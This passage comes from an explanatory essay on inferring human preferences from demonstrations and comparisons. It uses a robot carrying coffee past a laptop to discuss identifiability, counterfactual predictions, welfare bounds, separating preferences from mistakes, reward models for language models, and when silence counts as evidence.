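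Liampas combined cautious planning with questions to a simulated person, and introduced new features as the robot encountered new grids. While the reward was still very uncertain, cautious planning cut the variance of the robot's plans almost in half but earned considerably less reward. This loss of reward largely disappeared once the person's answers had determined the weights.

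## What can be inferred about human preferences from behaviour with gaps?

A robot can plan even when a weight is undetermined, but researchers often want to know the weight so they can learn about the teacher. They may want to predict what the teacher will do at the same table, predict what the teacher will do at a different table, or say what would be good for the teacher. Gaps in the demonstrations affect these three claims very differently. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) similarly distinguishes programs that only have to imitate someone, which can do without the person's true intentions, from programs meant to find out what the person wants, which can't.

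### Predictions for the same table

All the weight vectors in the identified set give each behaviour the same probability in the demonstrated scenes. If the laptop was at the far edge of the table in those scenes, laptop weights of 0 and −5 predict the teacher's next run there equally well. Gaps in the demonstrations therefore don't affect predictions for the same setting, as long as nothing outside the model changes, such as how tired the teacher is.

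We can compare the values of different plans in that setting without knowing the reward. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) proves this for Boltzmann behaviour. Any two rewards that fit the same behaviour differ only by potential shaping, which adds the same expected amount to the value of every plan from a given starting state, so it cancels when we subtract one plan's value from another's.

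We can therefore use the logarithm of each action's probability as a stand-in for the reward. If the teacher takes the far route with probability 0.881 and the close one with probability 0.119, then ln 0.881 − ln 0.119 = 2, so always going far is worth 2 units more than always going close. This holds even if the laptop's owner sits right behind it and we can't tell whether the teacher is protecting the laptop or the owner.

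The result requires the data to cover every state and every action with some minimum probability. The data don't meet this condition if a laptop was never within reach. The inferred values are also in units of the teacher's noise, and they are the teacher's true values only if the teacher was attending to everything.

### Predictions after a change

Economists call a prediction about a changed setting a *counterfactual*. It is identifiable if every reward that fits the data gives the same prediction. In *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) show that a counterfactual is identifiable when the change adds an amount fixed in advance to the reward for an option and, in general, when it removes an option. It usually isn't identifiable when the change scales one part of the reward by a percentage or gives one group of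 people the preferences of another.

For example, with the owner directly behind the laptop, the demonstrations determine only that the laptop's and owner's weights add up to −2. If we subtract one unit of reward for taking the close route, the total becomes −3 however the −2 is split, and the teacher goes wide 95% of the time. But if we replace the laptop with one that matters twice as much, the prediction depends on the split. With weights of −2 for the laptop and 0 for the owner, the total becomes −4 and the teacher goes wide 98% of the time. With 0 for the laptop and −2 for the owner, the total stays at −2 and the teacher goes wide 88% of the time.

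The difference can be much larger than this. Kalouptsidi and her co-authors simulate a firm that decides each period whether to be in a market. Its behaviour isn't enough to determine all three of its entry cost, fixed cost and scrap value (what it recovers on leaving), so researchers usually set one of them to zero. The table shows the effect of this when the firm is outside the market and demand is low.

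| | True payoffs | Scrap value set to 0 | Fixed cost set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry cost | 9 | −0.5 | 113.5 |
| Chance of entering, no subsidy | 73.0% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Chance with a subsidy of 0.9 | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Chance with a subsidy of 10% of the entry cost | 80.3% | 72.5% | 99.8% |
| Gain in the firm's value from the 0.9 subsidy | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Gain in the firm's value from the 10% subsidy | 5.5 | −0.3 | 89.8 |

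All three sets of payoffs fit the original behaviour perfectly and give the same prediction for the fixed subsidy. For the percentage subsidy, one wrong assumption leads to the prediction that the firm will enter less often, because under that assumption the entry cost becomes a small payment to the firm and the subsidy becomes a tax on it.

The same thing happened with real data on American farmland. The researchers fitted one model with the unknown switching costs of leaving land out of crops set to zero, and a second with those costs estimated from land resale prices. The resale data rejected the assumption of zero costs, but both models gave a long-run elasticity of 0.57, meaning that a 10% rise in crop returns increases cropland by nearly 6%. For a change resembling a fertilizer tax, the first model predicted a 32% increase in cropland and the second predicted a 16% decrease.

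A change in the dynamics, meaning where actions lead, is riskier still. Rawat and Rust explain that rewards which agree in one environment can predict different behaviour once the dynamics change. For example, using the log-probabilities of the teacher's actions as the reward fits the teacher's behaviour perfectly. But if pushing left used to take the cup away from the laptop, this reward is higher for pushing left, even after somebody moves the laptop to the left. Rawat and Rust give the example of a self-driving car that learns its reward from city traffic and then drives badly in the countryside.

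A short list of features protects against some of this, since a weight on distance from the laptop still applies when the laptop is moved. Kalouptsidi and her co-authors likewise find that most of the changes in dynamics simulated in published studies become identifiable under those studies' assumptions about the form of the payoffs. But the assumptions have to be right, and no list of features helps if the laptop was never in reach during the demonstrations.

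### What is good for the person

We can know how somebody will behave after a change without knowing whether they will be better off. Kalouptsidi and her co-authors prove that identifying behaviour is necessary but not sufficient for identifying welfare.

Ana and Ben both take the far route 55% of the time, Ana because she barely minds about the laptop (θ = −0.2) and Ben because he hardly thinks about it (θ = −4, β = 0.05). If we block the close route with a barrier, we know both will take the far route every time. If their close passes were slips, the barrier is worth 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.09 units per run to Ana and 0.45 × 4 = 1.8 to Ben. If putting it up takes one unit of effort per run, we should do so only for Ben, but we can't tell from past behaviour which of them we are dealing with.

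Whether the barrier helps or harms Ana depends on how we explain her inconsistency. In the economists' version of the Boltzmann model, she had a reason for each close pass that no feature records, such as a sore wrist that day. The barrier then only takes an option away from her, and her loss under the logit formula is ln(1/0.55) ≈ 0.6 units per run. The same 55% is therefore compatible with either a small gain or a larger loss.

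We can still report a range. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues derive bounds on behaviour and welfare after a change in *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals*. They show that if the outcome is a single number, the values that fit the data form an interval. If we assume that the close passes are slips and that attention lies between 0.05 and 1, the barrier is worth between 0.09 and 1.8 units to a person who goes wide 55% of the time. However, the 0.05 has to be assumed, and without a lower limit on attention the interval has no upper end.

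### Can behaviour alone separate preferences from mistakes?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that the problem goes well beyond inattention. They describe a person as a reward function together with a *planner*, which turns that reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and limitations. Even if we knew exactly what the person would do in every situation, any reward function would fit, because we could always pair it with a planner that produces the same behaviour.

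Suppose a teacher always steers round the laptop. Among the pairs that fit are:

- a competent planner and a dislike of coffee on laptops,
- a planner that always does the opposite of what would serve the person, and a wish to see coffee on the laptop,
- a planner that produces this movement whatever the reward is, and no preferences at all.

Amin and Singh could remove their experimental ambiguity by watching the person in more environments. That doesn't work here, because the person's planner may be perverse in every environment. Whatever the robot does, there is a reward under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible behaviour would.

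When several explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any pair that fits the behaviour can be used to compute it, and a few more lines of code then build the third pair in the list from that behaviour. The third pair is therefore never much longer than the shortest pair that fits. Preferring simplicity doesn't rule out the perverse pair either, because adding two minus signs to the competent pair produces it.

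They also conjecture that the true description is longer than these, because it has to include how strongly each bias affects each kind of decision, and human biases are full of arbitrary detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. The proofs assume a reasonable programming language, because one could design a language in which the true description is a single character.

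The ambiguity between not caring and not attending is one instance of the problem. A zero weight on the laptop with an attentive planner fits the behaviour as well as a large weight with a planner that ignores the laptop. The zero weight is arguably simpler, since it needs no special exception in the planner, but that is not evidence of how the teacher feels about the laptop. The attention model is a mild case because it requires β to be zero or more, which rules out the perverse planner.

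### Which assumptions are enough?

Armstrong and Mindermann say that their result is "no reason for despair". People constantly judge what others want and what mistakes they make, and these judgements often agree, so people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a small set of them, with enough data, will determine the rest.

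When the reward is hardly in doubt, one approach is to assume it and use behaviour to infer people's beliefs or attention. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that assumes a server wants to win the game. The researchers used the serves to infer how likely each player thought different serves were to succeed, and they attributed poor choices to mistaken beliefs. For the cup, we could assume that almost everyone wants to keep coffee off a working laptop, and use the demonstrations to estimate attention.

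Another approach is to assume only that people improve. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers a person who starts out acting badly and learns from the rewards they receive. If we assume only that their average loss per step shrinks towards zero, copying their most recent choice in each situation is eventually nearly as good as acting on their true reward. But no method is guaranteed to recover the reward, because the person's choices may show only which action is best. If we also assume that they choose by the Boltzmann formula and that their estimates converge on the truth, we can recover the reward, up to a constant, from how often they take each action.

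A teacher who has carried a cup past the laptop a thousand times without a spill has had no spill to learn from. Their habits may never improve in this respect, so even this mild assumption can be wrong exactly where the demonstrations have a gap.

The reminder test also assumes that naming the laptop changes attention but not preferences. This assumption is modest, and researchers can check parts of it. They can also test a model's predictions. Rawat and Rust cite work in which a model fitted to a control group correctly predicted how a treatment group's behaviour would change in a field experiment.

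Such a success supports the first two kinds of claim much more than the third. A perverse planner with the reversed reward yields the same predictions as the competent planner in every experiment, so no test of predictions can rule it out. We reject it because it is an absurd account of a person. Similarly, when Ben starts avoiding the laptop after a reminder, we conclude that he cared all along, rather than that the reminder flustered him into acting against his wishes. That default seems right to me for coffee and laptops, but it is a judgement about which of his choices to trust.

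### What happens when the assumptions are wrong?

A model of human behaviour will always be somewhat wrong, so Skalse and Abate ask whether a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. They derive exact conditions on how far a demonstrator can depart from the standard models before the inferred reward becomes misleading.

In the cup task, an error about the teacher's attention can be harmless or harmful. Suppose the true weights are −2 for laptop proximity and −1 for tilt, and the program assumes the teacher gives both features full attention. If the teacher gives both features half their attention, the program estimates −1 and −0.5. The ratio is still 2, so the robot chooses the same best path. If the teacher gives only the laptop half their attention, the program estimates −1 and −1. The robot does not take a detour that adds 1.5 units of tilt to avoid one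 unit of proximity, although the teacher would want it to.

The earlier experiments that Skalse and Abate review had mixed results. One study used a range of models from behavioural psychology and found that a wrong model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the model improves. Another found that a mistake about which options the person had can be catastrophic in some cases. In a third, the researchers tried to learn the model of behaviour from data instead of assuming it, and ran into serious practical difficulties.

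### Comparisons that train language models

Developers of language models often collect *comparison data*, in which a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. They fit a reward model to these choices, usually with the Boltzmann formula, and then train the language model to score well on it. The formula uses only the difference in reward between the two answers, so any bonus that depends on the prompt alone cancels. Such a bonus doesn't change which answer to a given prompt scores higher, but because it cancels, we can't tell from the comparisons whether a score of 5 for a medical answer is as good as a score of 5 for a recipe.

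A quality that is the same in both answers cancels too. If neither answer in any pair contains a factual error, the comparisons give no information about the weight on errors, just as demonstrations with the laptop at the far edge of the table give none about θ_laptop. If the longer answer is always more accurate, in proportion to its extra length, the comparisons determine only a combination of the weights on length and accuracy.

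Raters can also overlook a difference between two answers. Suppose they compare 100 pairs that differ only in that one answer contains an error. They give the error a weight of −3 when they notice it, which happens in one pair in ten. They then pick the correct answer about 95% of the time in the ten pairs where they notice the error and half the time in the other 90, or in 54.5 pairs out of 100 on average. The fitted weight is −ln(54.5/45.5), or about −0.18, with a standard error of 0.2. Collecting 10,000 such pairs would cut the standard error to 0.02 but leave the estimate at about −0.18.

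If the developers pointed out the error in each pair, about 90 pairs would be enough to estimate the true weight with a standard error of 0.5.

Accurately predicting held-out comparisons doesn't show that a reward model has the right weights, because those comparisons come from the same setting as the training data. Training a language model on the reward then changes the setting, because the language model produces answers unlike the ones that people compared. Tien and colleagues' simulated robots failed because of the same kind of change.

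### When does silence count as evidence?

A teacher who does nothing to protect the laptop may not care about it, or we may be unable to infer anything from their inaction. We can decide between these readings by asking how likely a teacher who did care would have been to act, for example by steering wide, moving the laptop or speaking up. Such a teacher would act only if they had the chance, noticed the laptop, understood the risk and found acting easy enough to be worth the effort.

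If q is the probability that all of these hold and the person acts, someone who cares doesn't act with probability 1 − q, while someone who doesn't care never acts. Seeing no action therefore multiplies the odds that the person doesn't care by 1/(1 − q). The numbers in the table are invented but plausible.

| Situation | Has a chance | Notices the risk | Acts on it | Odds of indifference multiplied by |
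|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop out of reach | 0% | – | – | 1 |
| Laptop in reach, teacher watching the rim of the cup | 100% | 10% | 90% | 1.1 |
| Teacher reminded, but avoiding the laptop needs an awkward tilt | 100% | 90% | 20% | 1.2 |
| Teacher reminded, wide route easy | 100% | 90% | 90% | 5.3 |
| Robot stops above the keyboard and asks whether to go on | 100% | 99% | 95% | 17 |

In the first three rows, we should treat the gap as practically no evidence and leave the weight where it was. In the last two, it is reasonable to read the gap as indifference, though a very low priority would look much the same. We can still learn something from the awkward tilt if we know that the teacher considered both features, because it limits how much they can care about the laptop, which must matter less to them than the tilt.

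Repeated runs can be weaker evidence of indifference than they seem, because a teacher who overlooks the laptop once may overlook it every time. If a teacher who cares about the laptop has an independent 10% chance of noticing it on each run, ten runs with no response to the laptop multiply the odds of indifference by about 2.9. But if one such teacher in ten always notices it and the others never do, ten or even a thousand of these runs multiply the odds by only about 1.1.

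The inference also depends on what we believed beforehand. If 95% of people want to protect a laptop, there is still a 78% chance that a teacher wants to protect it when they are silent about it despite a reminder and an easy way round. If only 5% of people mind about an apple, the same silence lowers the chance that the teacher does to about 1%. This supports treating silence about apples and laptops differently, as Merker and colleagues' language-model filter in effect does, but the justification comes from knowledge about people in general.

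A teacher who gives spoken instructions without mentioning the laptop may still care about it. People leave out what they think is obvious, even when saying it would take almost no effort, and few hosts tell a guest not to pour coffee on the computer. The teacher's silence becomes informative once they can see that the robot hasn't understood, for example because it is already carrying the cup towards the keyboard.
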